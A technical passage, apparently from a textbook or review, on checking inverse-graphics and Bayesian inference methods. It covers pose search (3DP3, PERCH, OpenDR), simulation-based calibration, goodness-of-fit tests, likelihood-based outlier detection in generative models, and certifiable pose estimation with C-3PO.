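3DP3, by Gothoskar and colleagues, bases its pose proposals on the geometry of the depth image. It finds clusters of observed points that the current scene doesn't explain, and places the object at the centre of each cluster in 24 orientations. Three clusters give 72 starting poses, compared with 576 million on the full grid. It then adjusts each pose to fit the data, using only the surfaces that would be visible from the camera. Finally, it scores the adjusted poses under the full model and proposes them in proportion to their scores.

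Other proposals in 3DP3 change which object rests on which without moving anything. The rendering, and therefore the likelihood, stays the same, so these moves depend on the prior rather than on how well the scene matches the image.

The proposer's own probabilities matter only if the system has to report how probable the best scene it found is, as well as the scene itself. In that case, the acceptance rule needs the correct value of q. Suppose a network proposes left-facing mugs nine times as often as right-facing ones, but the code records the two as equally likely to be proposed. The samples will then contain too many left-facing mugs, even though every individual score is correct.

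### Following the gradient

Random changes waste a lot of renderings. If a rendered mug is slightly too far to the left, the residuals already contain enough information to show which way to move it. Loper and Black (2014), in *OpenDR*, described a renderer that also calculates how each pixel would change if the scene changed slightly. Let rᵢ(S) be the residual at pixel i, and let E(S) be the sum of the squared residuals. Gradient descent repeats the update

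S ← S − η × ∂E/∂S, where ∂E/∂S = 2 Σᵢ rᵢ × ∂rᵢ/∂S

The step size η controls how much the scene changes at each update. OpenDR's derivatives are approximate because a tiny movement at an object's edge can abruptly switch a pixel from showing the mug to showing the wall behind it, and such a switch has no ordinary derivative.

The method needs a good starting point. If the rendered mug doesn't overlap the real one and the background is plain, moving the rendered mug slightly doesn't change the total error, so the gradient is zero and gives no direction. The gradient is also zero if the rendered handle is hidden behind the mug, because a small turn changes nothing visible. Blur helps when the mugs don't overlap, as it did for the letters.

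Loper and Black call OpenDR a local optimisation method, and used it to estimate human body shape from depth and colour images. When the gradient reaches zero, the search may have found the best scene, or only a mediocre one whose immediate neighbours are worse. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, where researchers developed both OpenDR and the informed sampler, presents the sampler as its tool for more global search.

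### Search with a guarantee

None of these methods can show, after a finite run, that no better scene exists. *PERCH* (Narayanan and Likhachev, 2015) does this for a restricted problem. The system is given the identity and a 3D model of each object on a table. The objects may slide and turn but not tip over, so each pose is described by three numbers instead of six. Even so, trying every arrangement of three objects, with 100 positions and ten orientations each, would require a billion renderings.

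PERCH scores a scene by comparing the observed points from a depth camera with the rendered ones. The cost is

J = (observed points with no rendered point nearby) + (rendered points with no observed point nearby)

where "nearby" meant within three millimetres in the main tests. PERCH adds objects one at a time, in an order that never lets a new object hide one that is already there. Each object then adds its own share to the cost, and later additions can't reduce it. If a bowl in a certain place already leaves 500 points unexplained, every complete scene with the bowl in that place will cost at least 500.

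This lets the search discard huge numbers of scenes without rendering them. It keeps a list of partial scenes and their errors, and the lowest error on the list is a lower limit on the error of anything it hasn't yet explored. The user chooses a factor w, and PERCH guarantees a scene whose error is at most w times the minimum. With w = 3, if the best scene leaves 200 points unexplained, the one PERCH returns will leave at most 600. The guarantee holds even if the rules that decide where to look first are unreliable. Narayanan and Likhachev used two simple rules, one favouring nearly complete scenes and the other favouring overlap with the data, and they point out that a trained detector could serve as another.

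In a test on 80 objects in 22 scenes, PERCH with w = 3 rendered an average of 15,564 candidate scenes and took 6.5 minutes on two 40-core cloud machines. It placed 69 of the 80 objects within ten centimetres of their true positions, the loosest measure of success in the test.

The guarantee covers only scenes on a grid with four-centimetre steps, adjusted by a local alignment, and only searches that finish, whereas the tests had a limit of 15 minutes per scene. More importantly, as Narayanan and Likhachev say, it limits the number of unexplained points but not the error in the poses. In the example above, the returned scene could leave 400 more points unexplained than the best one. A small object such as a marker pen may produce fewer than 400 points in the whole depth image, so the returned scene could put it on the wrong side of the table without violating the guarantee.

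### Planting the answer

Most searches come with no useful guarantee for a finite run, so we need to test them. We can invent a scene, render it, and see if the search recovers it, but we learn little from one such trial, as Talts, Betancourt and colleagues (2018) explain in *Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration*. The noise in a single simulated image may be unusual enough that a correct search gives the true scene low probability. A faulty search that reports far too much uncertainty would include the true scene and appear to pass.

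Their solution is to run many trials and look at the pattern. Here is how it would work for a program that estimates the distance to a mug:

1. Draw 1,000 scenes from the prior and note the mug's true distance in each.
2. Render each scene and add noise in the way the likelihood specifies.
3. Run the search on each image and collect 99 posterior samples of the distance.
4. Count how many of the 99 are smaller than the true distance. This count is the rank, a whole number from 0 to 99.
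5. Plot a histogram of the 1,000 ranks.

If the search is correct, the histogram should be flat apart from random variation. The true scene came from the prior and produced the image, so it is a random draw from the posterior for that image. A correct search adds 99 more draws from the same posterior, so the true distance is equally likely to have any rank among the 100.

With two ranks per bar, the histogram has 50 bars and an average of 20 trials in each. Counts from about 10 to 32 are within the range that should contain 99% of bars if the search is correct. Other shapes indicate what has gone wrong:

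| Shape of the histogram | Likely fault |
|---|---|
| High at both ends | The search reports too little uncertainty, or successive samples are too similar |
| High in the middle | The search reports too much uncertainty |
| Too many low ranks | The estimated distances are too large |
| Too many high ranks | The estimated distances are too small |

Successive samples from Metropolis-Hastings are usually similar because each scene is a small change from the last. Talts and colleagues recommend keeping only widely spaced samples, so that any remaining peaks indicate a real fault. When they tested a fast approximate method in Stan, a widely used statistics package, they found a strong bias even on simple linear regression. *Validating uncertainty propagation approaches for two-stage Bayesian spatial models using simulation-based calibration* (2025) applies the same test to models of spatial data.

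The main drawback is computing time. The cubical room took about 11 milliseconds to render on one processor core. At that speed, 1,000 trials take about 31 hours if each search needs 10,000 renderings. The trials can run in parallel on different machines, and even a few will expose gross errors.

The original test also has a flaw, because a search that ignores the image and returns random scenes from the prior would pass it. The true scene is also a random draw from the prior, so the ranks come out flat. Modrák, Moon and colleagues (2022), in *Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation*, fixed this by ranking quantities that depend on the data as well as on the scene, and they recommend the likelihood in particular. The true scene will usually match its own image far better than 99 random scenes do, so the broken search produces many very high ranks. Their version also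 breaks ties at random, which makes the test usable for discrete choices such as the identity of a letter.

Whether a histogram reveals a faulty search still depends on the quantity chosen. In the cubical room, all 24 camera poses fit equally well, so a search that missed three of them could produce a flat histogram for the likelihood. Histograms for the camera's position and direction might show the fault, but the effect could be too small to see in 1,000 trials.

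### Measuring the error of a search

A rank histogram reveals faults but doesn't measure how far a search's output is from the true posterior. *Measuring the reliability of MCMC inference with bidirectional Monte Carlo* (Grosse, Ancha and Roy, 2016) puts an upper limit on that distance, measured by the symmetrised Kullback-Leibler divergence. This divergence is zero if two distributions are identical, and one for two bell curves of the same width whose centres are one standard deviation apart.

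The method starts with a random scene from the prior and introduces the image gradually. At each stage, the search aims for a distribution proportional to

P(S) × P(I | S)^β

while β rises from zero, where the image has no influence, to one, where the distribution is the posterior. Adding up the change in β times the current log-likelihood at every stage gives an estimate of log P(I), the logarithm of the denominator in Bayes' rule. This estimate is too low on average, and a worse search makes it lower. Running the process in reverse, from an exact sample of the posterior back to the prior, gives an estimate that is too high on average. The average gap between the two estimates is at least as large as the divergence.

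Exact samples from the posterior are normally unavailable, but for a simulated image, the scene that produced it is one. Grosse and colleagues checked the method on small problems where they could calculate the true divergence. On a problem with four regions separated by a barrier, the true divergence was 1.09 and the method's upper limit was 1.18. On an easier problem, the limit was 0.07, more than ten times the true value of 0.005, but still low enough to show that the search was working well. They also found a bug in WebPPL, a probabilistic programming language, while using the method.

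For real data, they suggest simulating data that resembles it and checking that the search behaves similarly on both. They describe this step as heuristic. Finding a scene that fits an image may well be easier when the image shows a simulated kitchen than when it shows a real one.

*AIDE* (Cusumano-Towner and Mansinghka, 2017) avoids this step by testing a search on the real image itself. It compares a fast search with a much slower one, treated as a gold standard, and estimates an upper limit on the divergence between their outputs. This requires the probability that each search would return a given scene, which is hard to calculate because the search could have reached that scene in many ways. AIDE estimates this probability by reconstructing random choices that could have led the search there.

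In one experiment, the posterior had two peaks and the fast search missed one of them. A common check, which compares estimates of log P(I), suggested that the search had nearly finished. AIDE detected the missing peak, but it would have shown close agreement if the gold standard had missed the same peak. Cusumano-Towner and Mansinghka say that ensuring an accurate gold standard is intrinsically hard, and suggest first building confidence in it on simulated data. They also found that AIDE was not yet practical for ordinary Metropolis-Hastings, because it greatly overestimated the error. This limits its use in inverse graphics, since the text and road programs use that method.

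### What these tests leave out

All these tests compare a search with the model's own posterior, so they can't show that the model is right about the world. Talts and colleagues describe their test as "limited exclusively to the computational aspect" of an analysis, and Modrák and colleagues say that the test cannot reveal a mismatch between the model and the process that produced the real data.

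A calibration test would not have revealed the road program's trouble with intersections. Its simulated scenes would all come from the program's own prior and show a single two-lane road, so a perfect search would produce flat histograms even over a million trials. AIDE would run on a real photograph of an intersection, but it would only compare two searches for the best two-lane road. To catch the mismatch, someone would have to look at the residuals between the rendered road and the photograph, or simulate new images from the fitted model and compare them with real ones.

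## What a fit score does and does not say

Fit can be relative or absolute. Relative fit is how well one scene explains the image compared with another. Absolute fit is whether the mismatch between a scene's rendering and the photograph is small enough to be noise. Bayes' rule uses only relative fit, so a posterior can put nearly all its probability on a scene that fits terribly. For example, a two-lane road may be the road program's best explanation of an intersection and still be a bad one.

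### A hundred pixels

Take an image of only 100 pixels, and suppose we know that the camera adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each. To score a scene, we render it, divide each residual by σ, square the results and add them up:

χ² = Σᵢ (rᵢ / σ)²

If the scene is true, the residuals are pure noise. Each term then averages one, so the sum averages 100, with a standard deviation of √200, or about 14. The log-likelihood is minus half this sum plus a constant, so for two scenes

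log [P(I | S₁) / P(I | S₂)] = (χ²₂ − χ²₁) / 2

Suppose a mug with its handle on the left scores 104 and the same mug with its handle on the right scores 130. The log-likelihoods differ by 13 nats, the unit for natural logarithms. If the priors are equal, the odds are e¹³, or about 440,000 to 1, in favour of the left. The left-handle scene also fits well on its own. A score of 130 is only mildly suspicious on its own, since a true scene scores that high about one time in 40. Comparing two scenes directly can therefore separate them far more sharply than testing either one alone.

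Now suppose that the object is a teapot and the program can render only mugs. The two poses score 400 and 426. The difference is still 26, so the odds are still 440,000 to 1, and if these are the only candidates, the program will give the left-handed mug a probability of 99.9998%. But 400 is 21 standard deviations above the average for a true scene, so neither pose fits.

A score can also be too low. A rendering that matched the photograph exactly would score zero, the best likelihood possible, but real noise should practically always prevent this. A very low score suggests that the noise estimate is too high or that the model is flexible enough to copy the noise. Adjusting the six numbers of a pose lowers the expected score only from 100 to about 94, but a program that could choose each pixel's colour separately would score zero on any photograph, including the teapot. *Machine Learning*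 (2025) describes the same problem in autoencoders, networks that compress an image and then reconstruct it. If the network is too flexible, it reproduces whatever it receives, so a small error doesn't show that the image resembles the training data.

### The wrong noise level, and pixels that aren't independent

Doubling the assumed noise halves every standardised residual and so quarters its square. The teapot's score falls from 400 to 100, which is the ideal score for a mug.

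A program that infers σ, as the text program does, can make this mistake on its own. With 100 pixels, doubling σ subtracts 100 × log 2, or 69 nats, from the log-likelihood, but here it also adds (400 − 100) / 2, or 150 nats, so the larger value has the higher likelihood. At the σ with the highest likelihood, χ² is exactly 100, so such a program will pass a χ² test on every photograph. The inferred σ is still informative if someone compares it with an independent measurement, made, for example, by photographing a motionless scene many times and measuring how much each pixel varies.

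The assumption of independence matters just as much. Suppose our image was made by enlarging a 25-pixel image, so its values come in identical blocks of four. The scores are still 104 and 130, but they now count each measurement four times. The correct difference is 13 / 4 = 3.25 nats, which gives odds of about 26 to 1. The spread of scores for a true scene also doubles, to 28, so a score of 130 is no longer suspicious.

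| Situation | Scores of the two scenes | Odds between them | Score expected of a true scene |
|---|---|---|---|
| One scene fits | 104 and 130 | 440,000 to 1 | 100 ± 14 |
| Neither fits | 400 and 426 | 440,000 to 1 | 100 ± 14 |
| Neither fits, assumed noise doubled | 100 and 106.5 | 26 to 1 | 100 ± 14 |
| Pixels in blocks of four | 104 and 130 | 26 to 1 | 100 ± 28 |

Few photographs contain exact copies of pixels, but errors in the model have a similar effect. If the lamp is slightly brighter than the model assumes, every pixel on the desk is off in the same direction, and a likelihood that treats the pixels as independent counts this one error thousands of times. In an image of a million pixels, a difference of 0.001 in the average squared residual changes the log-likelihood by 500 nats, which gives odds with more than 200 digits. These odds are correct only if the errors are independent,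 which they rarely are in photographs.

### Where the misfit is

A total score also doesn't show where the errors are, but a residual map does, because it plots each residual at its own pixel. For example, a scene might score 130 on our 100 pixels, arranged in a ten-by-ten grid. If the squared residuals average 1.3σ² everywhere, the noise is probably a little stronger than we assumed. If they average σ² over most of the grid and 4σ² in a strip of ten pixels, the total is the same, but the program has probably missed something, such as a handle. The map can expose a bad scene even when the total is what we expect. If every residual is +σ in the left half and −σ in the right half, χ² is exactly 100, but real noise would almost never produce that pattern.

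People can learn a lot from such a map. A thin line along the edge of an object usually means that its pose is slightly off, while a solid patch suggests that the scene has an object too many or too few. For automatic checks, Wang, Dai and colleagues (2020), in *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models*, used a standard test for correlation. They predicted each pixel from the ones before it and calculated

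Q = N × Σₗ ρₗ²

where ρₗ is the correlation between residuals that are l places apart. For pure noise, each term averages about one. Among 100 residuals, a correlation of 0.5 adds 25 to Q. In the example with two halves, every residual equals the one directly below it, which adds 100. The test can establish that the residuals have structure, but somebody still has to look at the map to find out what is missing.

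### Comparing the photograph with simulated ones

How large does a patch of residuals have to be before it counts as a failure? Posterior predictive checks answer such questions by simulation, and *Detecting Conflicts in Evidence Synthesis Models Using Score Discrepancies* (2025) describes them as still the most widely used way to assess a Bayesian model. A check on a graphics program would go like this:

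1. Draw a scene S from the posterior for the real photograph I.
2. Render it and add noise as the likelihood specifies, which gives a simulated photograph I′.
3. Calculate some statistic T, such as the size of the largest patch of residuals with the same sign, for both I and I′.
4. Repeat this 1,000 times and count how often T is at least as large for the simulated photograph.

The resulting share estimates

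p = P( T(I′, S) ≥ T(I, S) | I )

*Posterior predictive p-values and the convex order* (2014) describes the posterior predictive p-value as the probability that the discrepancy would be as large tomorrow as it is today. If p is close to zero, the photograph has more of whatever T measures than the model can account for. Unlike simulation-based calibration, this check uses a real photograph, so it can reveal faults in the model.

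The result depends heavily on T. If the noise level is known, χ² is enough to expose the teapot, because almost none of the simulated photographs would score anywhere near 400. If the program has inferred σ, the estimate grows to cover the misfit, so the simulated photographs score about the same as the real one and p is about one half however poor the fit. Using the largest patch as T would still work, because simulated noise doesn't form teapot-shaped patches. *Computational statistics using the Bayesian Inference Engine* (2012) advises choosing a statistic that is relevant to the assumption being tested.

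Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, proved that for essentially any statistic calculated from a single image, there are other sources of images that it detects no better than chance. In one example, they draw points from a round, two-dimensional bell curve and move each one onto a diagonal line without changing its distance from the centre. The points now form a line, but their likelihoods under the original curve have exactly the same distribution as before.

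A statistic can also be too sensitive. The road program's likelihood treats each pixel's colour as an independent draw from the table for its region, so a photograph simulated from it would look like coloured static. Almost any statistic that compares neighbouring pixels would therefore reject the program on every real photograph, even those of ordinary roads. A more useful statistic for finding intersections would be the number of road-coloured pixels outside the proposed road, compared with the same count in both ordinary road photographs and simulated ones.

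The check is also weakened by using the photograph twice, once to fit the scene and once to test it. Fitting can distort the scene's parameters to make up for a fault in the model. *Rejoinder* (2008), a contribution to a debate about checking hierarchical models, calls such parameters "overtuned". Overtuning makes the misfit look smaller than it should and pushes p towards one half, so the check may miss the fault.

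The usual remedy is to fit the model to one part of the data and test it on the rest, as *Calibrated Model Criticism Using Split Predictive Checks* (2022) proposes. It isn't obvious how to split a single image this way. Sprunck, Pereyra and Liaudat (2025), in *Bayesian Model Selection and Misspecification Testing in Imaging Inverse Problems*, use data fission, which splits the measurements at random. If a pixel has value y and Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, the method draws a random number w from a Gaussian with mean zero and the same σ. The values y + w and y − w then have independent noise, so a scene fitted to one set of values can't have copied the noise in the other. However, each set is noisier than the original, and σ must be known. Sprunck and colleagues combined data fission with cross-validation and detected misspecified imaging models accurately, with little computation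 and without true images for comparison.

### What an outlier term conceals

The outlier term in 3DP3's likelihood limits how much a single bad reading can lower the log-likelihood. With the illustrative settings used earlier, the limit is about 7.7 nats. Under a plain Gaussian with a standard deviation of one centimetre, a depth reading half a metre from the nearest surface would lower it by 50² / 2 = 1,250 nats, more than 160 times as much.

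The same limit applies to points that aren't faulty. Suppose a cracker box shares a table with a mug that is missing from the hypothesis, and the mug produces 500 points. Nearly every pose of the box leaves those points unexplained and receives the same penalty for them, so the mug barely affects which pose scores best. The program can then report the box correctly and with high confidence while leaving out the mug. This is convenient if a robot only needs to find the box, but dangerous if the mug is in the way.

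An outlier term also weakens the test of absolute fit. Suppose a scene lacks the mug's handle, which puts ten of our image's 100 pixels six standard deviations off. Under the plain Gaussian, χ² is about 90 + 360 = 450, an obvious failure. But a model in which a tenth of the pixels are outliers predicts ten of them, so the failure shows only in their position. The model scatters outliers at random, and if the handle's pixels form a solid two-by-five block, the chance of ten random pixels in a ten-by-ten grid doing the same is about one in 160 billion. Likewise, if Bayes3D infers an outlier share of 10%, the cause may be a noisy camera or an entire missing object, and a map of the outliers would usually show which.

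### Unfamiliar images with high likelihoods

A single number that could be used to detect images outside the model's range would be simpler. P(I), the denominator in Bayes' rule, looks like a good candidate. It averages the likelihood over all scenes, weighted by their priors, so it ought to be low when no scene explains the image. P(I) is hard to calculate for graphics programs, but some neural networks that learn from images alone can calculate or approximate their own version of it, so they are a good place to test the idea.

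*Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2018) reports a test in which a network gave unfamiliar images a higher likelihood, on average, than familiar ones. The network, Glow, is a normalizing flow, which turns an image reversibly into a set of numbers that should look like Gaussian noise. The researchers trained it on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles. They then measured its likelihood for new CIFAR-10 photographs and for SVHN, a collection of house numbers it was not trained on. The CIFAR-10 photographs averaged 3.46 bits for each of an image's 3,072 colour values and the house numbers averaged 2.39, where fewer bits mean a higher likelihood. Over a whole image, that is a difference of about 2,300 nats in favour of the house numbers.

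Two other kinds of network gave the same result, and averaging five copies of Glow didn't help. Images of a single uniform colour scored best, at 0.59 bits. The problem did not occur in reverse, since a Glow trained on house numbers gave CIFAR-10 photographs a lower likelihood. Strangely, the network trained on CIFAR-10 never generated anything that looked like a house number.

Nalisnick and colleagues suggested that the house numbers "sit inside" CIFAR-10, with a similar average but less variation, and so lie closer to the peak of the distribution. Their mathematics covered only a simplified version of Glow. Lu, Hao and Chen tested the idea on ordinary Glow in *Deep Networks Favor Simple Data* (2026) by adding a tiny amount of noise to the house numbers. Pixel variance rose only from 0.05023 to 0.05027, still well below CIFAR-10's 0.06262, but the likelihoods fell below those of the CIFAR-10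 photographs. Variance alone therefore can't explain why ordinary Glow gives the original house numbers higher likelihoods.

*Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019), a second paper by the same lead researcher, argued that the likelihood can be too high, just as χ² can be too low. In our example, the density is highest when the residual is zero at every pixel, yet almost every real set of residuals has a χ² near 100. The paper therefore proposed flagging images whose likelihood is unusually high or unusually low.

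Zhang and colleagues blame the networks instead. They argue that CIFAR-10 would never contain a house number, however many photographs one added to it, so a perfect model would give house numbers a probability of zero. They also show how small the mistake can be. If a million familiar images are equally probable and a model wrongly moves 1% of the probability to 10,000 unfamiliar ones, each unfamiliar image has a probability of one in a million, slightly more than each familiar one. The model still generates familiar images 99% of the time, and its average log-likelihood on them falls by only 0.01.

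Kamkari, Ross and colleagues offer a compatible account in *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (2024). The probability of a region is roughly its density times its volume, and simple images occupy less volume because they can vary in fewer ways than complex ones. A network can therefore give simple images very high density and still almost never generate them. This explains how the two observations can both be true, but not why networks put high density on simple images. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson found in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data* (2020) that flows learn correlations between nearby pixels that aren't specific to the training images, which may be part of the reason.

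Lu and colleagues found that several quite different kinds of network gave simple images a higher density, even within CIFAR-10. They then retrained three of the networks on only the photograph with the lowest density, which was a complex one. Glow and iGPT still ranked thousands of unseen images almost as before, with correlations of 0.84 to 0.96 with the original ranking, but for PixelCNN++ the correlation was only 0.13. Lu and colleagues regard the cause as an open problem. Better networks don't seem to solve it, since *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) found no strong association between a generative model's quality and its ability to spot unfamiliar images.

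The most promising fix resembles a residual map. *The Signal in the Noise* (Bomatter, Geary and Gouk, 2026) uses a flow to turn an image back into noise, then tests whether the noise values are independent and follow a bell curve. The table gives the probability that each method rates a random unfamiliar image as more suspicious than a random CIFAR-10 photograph, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

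| Method | House numbers | Celebrity faces |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 0.105 | 0.496 |
| Likelihood unusual in either direction | 0.790 | 0.421 |
| Tests on the recovered noise | 0.946 | 0.671 |

The recovered noise from the images that failed has patterns, such as checkerboards. But large areas of plain background also leave visible patches, even in familiar photographs, so some alarms are false. The figure of 0.671 for faces is also too low to rely on.

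### Whether graphics programs have the same problem

These experiments compare the scores of different images, whereas inverse graphics mostly compares different scenes for one image. *Perfect density models cannot guarantee anomaly detection* (2020) points out that densities change when we express the data differently. If we record brightness on a logarithmic scale, for example, the density of each image is multiplied by a factor that depends on the image, so the ranking of images can change even under a perfect model. When we compare two scenes for one image, the factor is the same for both and cancels, so the choice between a left-handed and a right-handed mug is unaffected.

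An alarm based on P(I), or on the likelihood of the best scene, is not reliable. The best evidence comes from Wang and colleagues, who fitted an ordinary multivariate Gaussian to CIFAR-10. Its likelihood scored 0.02 on the table's scale at flagging house numbers, even worse than Glow's, so the failure doesn't require deep learning. Their correlation test on the same Gaussian scored 0.95.

A graphics program that infers its noise level would probably fail in a similar way, although nobody seems to have run the experiment. Suppose the text program receives a blank image in the background colour. The empty scene matches it almost perfectly, so the inferred σ can become very small, and each halving of σ adds 69 nats to the log-likelihood for every 100 pixels. Prior odds of about one in a thousand against the empty scene subtract only 7 nats. The blank image could easily have a much higher likelihood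 than a CAPTCHA that the program reads correctly.

Fixing the noise level σ at a measured value removes most of this advantage, because the term in σ is then the same for every image of a given size. Even so, a black image taken with the lens cap on could score better than an image of a cluttered desk, because it contains less detail that could be rendered incorrectly.

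## When a good fit implies a correct answer

Roberts's program could get a block's distance badly wrong without any increase in its residual, so no test of absolute fit would have caught the error. In *Certifiable Object Pose Estimation*, Talak, Peng and Carlone (2023) worked out the additional conditions needed for a good fit to imply a correct answer. Their system, C-3PO, tries to check these conditions every time it estimates an object's pose.

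### Four premises and a short proof

Let Z* be the true scene, Z the estimate, X the data and φ the model's function from scenes to data. We also need a distance d between scenes. The estimate is ζ-correct (ζ is the Greek letter zeta) if d(Z, Z*) ≤ ζ, where ζ is the largest error that the user will accept. The solution space is the set of all scenes that would have produced the data,

S(X) = { Z : φ(Z) = X }

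and its diameter is the largest distance between any two scenes in it. The argument has four premises:

1. The data came from the model, so X = φ(Z*) for some scene Z* that the model can describe.
2. The estimate lies in the solution space. Talak and colleagues call this observable correctness, because one can check it without knowing the truth.
3. The solution space has a diameter below δ, a small number. They call this non-degeneracy.
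4. δ is at most ζ.

Z* is in S(X) because it produced the data, and Z is in S(X) because it fits the data. Since S(X) has a diameter below δ, any two scenes in it are less than δ apart, so d(Z, Z*) < δ ≤ ζ.

The proof doesn't depend on whether Z came from a long search, a neural network or a guess. It doesn't use the prior either, so a giant mug that fits counts as a possible answer however rare giant mugs are. Background knowledge can enter only as a hard limit on what the model can describe. For example, C-3PO has an exact 3D model of each object, including its size. This removes the ambiguity between size and distance, but the guarantee then depends on the object really having that size.

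In practice, nobody can list the solution space S(X) exactly. Talak and colleagues show that any larger set R that contains S(X) also works, provided that the estimate lies in R and the diameter of R is below δ. The truth lies in S(X) and therefore in R, so the same two-line argument applies. But a larger set may have a larger diameter, so the check will fail for some correct answers. A smaller set would be unsafe because it might leave out the truth. Thirty posterior samples that agree with one another are such a set, and their agreement doesn't prove that no other scene fits.

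Sensor noise makes a larger set necessary anyway, since no scene reproduces noisy data exactly. C-3PO's guarantee assumes that no measured point is off by more than a fixed amount. Gaussian noise has no such limit, so any scene could have produced the data and would belong in the solution space. One has to choose a cutoff for the error and accept some risk that the true scene falls outside it. If a depth camera records 10,000 points with independent Gaussian noise, a cutoff at four standard deviations would exclude the true scene nearly half the time, and a cutoff at six about once in 50,000 times.

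### A mug with a hidden handle

Suppose a mug has a body with a radius of 4 cm and a handle that extends 3 cm beyond it. The model has the mug's exact shape, but the camera sees the front of the body and not the handle. The body alone can hide the handle over 70 to 85 degrees of rotation, depending on the camera's distance. If a carton next to the mug extends this hidden range to 120 degrees, every pose in that range produces the same data.

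To find the diameter of this solution space, we need a distance between poses. Talak and colleagues use the Hausdorff distance. For every point on either surface, one finds the closest point on the other surface, and the largest of these gaps is the distance:

d(U, V) = max { max over x in U of D(x, V), max over x in V of D(x, U) }

where D(x, V) is the distance from the point x to the surface V. The tip of the handle is 7 cm from the mug's axis. If the handle points somewhere else in the other pose, the closest surface to that tip is the wall of the body, 3 cm away. This is true of any two poses more than about 25 degrees apart, so the diameter is 3 cm.

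With ζ = 1 cm, the check fails, as it should. With ζ = 5 cm, it passes, and the system can certify any pose in the range. The certificate is true, since no part of either surface is more than 3 cm from the other, but the tip of the real handle may be 12 cm from where the system puts it. This may be good enough for a robot that only has to avoid knocking the mug over, but a robot that has to grasp the handle learns almost nothing about where to reach.

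Measuring the distance as an angle of rotation would solve the problem for the mug, because the diameter would then be 120 degrees and the check would fail at any useful tolerance. But a plain drinking glass would also fail, because it looks the same however far one turns it, even though nobody needs to know which way it faces. Talak and colleagues chose the Hausdorff distance partly to avoid this. Whoever writes the specification therefore has to choose the distance as well as ζ, because "correct to within 5 cm" means little without a specified distance.

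### How C-3PO checks its answers

C-3PO receives the depth points of a single object, already separated from the rest of the scene, and a 3D model on which a person has marked keypoints, such as a point on a mug's handle. A neural network estimates where the keypoints are in the data, including those the camera can't see. The system finds the pose that best matches these estimates, then adjusts the estimates to bring the 3D model closer to the observed points.

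The check for observable correctness passes if every observed point lies within a tolerance ε of some point on the posed model:

maxᵢ minⱼ |xᵢ − mⱼ| < ε

where the xᵢ are the observed points and the mⱼ are points on the model. It works in one direction only. If the model has a surface in a place where the camera saw nothing, there is no penalty. For our mug, the handle could therefore be anywhere around the full circle, even in plain view. C-3PO's check thus uses a larger set, as the theory allows, although for the mug the diameter is still 3 cm.

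C-3PO checks for non-degeneracy using sets of keypoints rather than a calculated diameter. Talak and colleagues listed sets that should determine the pose if the camera sees them. The mug needs a keypoint on the handle, the cap needs one on the visor, and a box needs keypoints that show at least three of its sides. The check passes if every keypoint in at least one set lies close to an observed point. For most objects, they judged that any view was enough, so the check always passes.

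Talak and colleagues proved that a pose that passes both checks is ζ-correct for any ζ greater than ε plus the noise limit. The proof assumes that the noise stays within that limit, that the points on the 3D model are dense enough, and that the keypoint sets determine the pose within certain tolerances. For a cracker box, ε was 1.41 cm, so the guarantee for that box can't be tighter than 1.41 cm. The researchers chose the keypoint sets by hand, and they write that proving the sets determine the pose "is hard and we do not choose that route".

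A hand-made set can easily miss a case. For example, a straight-sided mug with a symmetrical handle, seen exactly from the side, would produce the same depth points if it were upside down. The keypoint on the handle is visible in both cases, so both checks pass, but the upside-down pose puts the floor of the mug at the wrong end, with its centre 4 cm from the nearest surface of the true mug. Talak and colleagues also suggest setting ε by grid search or by looking at which poses seem right, neither of which measures the noise. The theorem is sound, but nobody has verified that its conditions held in the experiments.

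### What the experiments found

The first experiment used 16 objects from ShapeNet, a library of 3D models, and tested each on 50 simulated depth views. The second used real depth images of household objects from the YCB collection. A pose counted as correct if its average surface error was below 5% of the object's diameter for ShapeNet, or below 2 cm for YCB. The table shows some of the objects for which the non-degeneracy check could fail.

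| Object | Correct, all outputs | Passed fit check | Correct among these | Passed both checks | Correct among these |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cap (ShapeNet) | 78% | 100% | 78% | 32% | 100% |
| Mug (ShapeNet) | 68% | 82% | 83% | 22% | 100% |
| Cracker box (YCB) | 68% | 98% | 69% | 42% | 100% |
| Power drill (YCB) | 86% | 72% | 97% | 56% | 100% |
| Wood block (YCB) | 62% | 58% | 48% | 22% | 100% |
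| Pudding box (YCB) | 50% | 46% | 26% | 8% | 100% |

The cap is the clearest example of how a good fit can be wrong. When only the round dome is visible, the 3D model fits the data with the visor pointing in many different directions. C-3PO was trained on unlabelled depth data, using only those of its own outputs that passed the fit check. By the end of training, its answers for all the test caps passed, but 22% of them were wrong. Requiring a visible visor removed all the errors but left two thirds of the caps without a certificate.

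For the pudding box, the outputs that passed the fit check were less accurate than the outputs as a whole, so choosing by residuals alone would have favored worse answers. This is probably because a view of a single face is the easiest to fit but reveals the least about the pose.

The perfect scores in the last column come from only 16 caps and 11 mugs. With a true error rate of 24%, 11 correct answers out of 11 would happen about one time in 20. The test also measured the average error, while the theorem limits the largest. If the handle of our mug made up a tenth of its surface, putting it in the wrong place would add at most 0.3 cm to the average. The test allows an average error of 5% of the diameter, which is over half a centimetre for our mug because it is at least 11 cm across, so it could count the pose as correct. The experiments therefore show that the two checks together are a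 good filter, but they don't fully test the guarantee.

The checks also rejected many correct answers. C-3PO got 39 of the 50 caps right and certified 16. It got all 50 chairs right, but only 12% of them passed the fit check. Rejecting correct answers may be acceptable for a robot that can move and look again, but is much less so for one that has to act on a single view.

In *A Correct-and-Certify Approach to Self-Supervise Object Pose Estimators*, Shi, Talak and colleagues (2023) dropped the check for non-degeneracy to handle realistic data, in which the software that separates an object from its surroundings mistakenly includes some background points. Their fit check requires only 90% of the observed points to lie close to the posed model. A second check compares the silhouette of the posed model with the object's outline in the colour image. They made this check very lenient because those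 outlines were inaccurate. For ten of the 21 YCB objects, a pose passed if its silhouette covered more than 5% of the outlined area.

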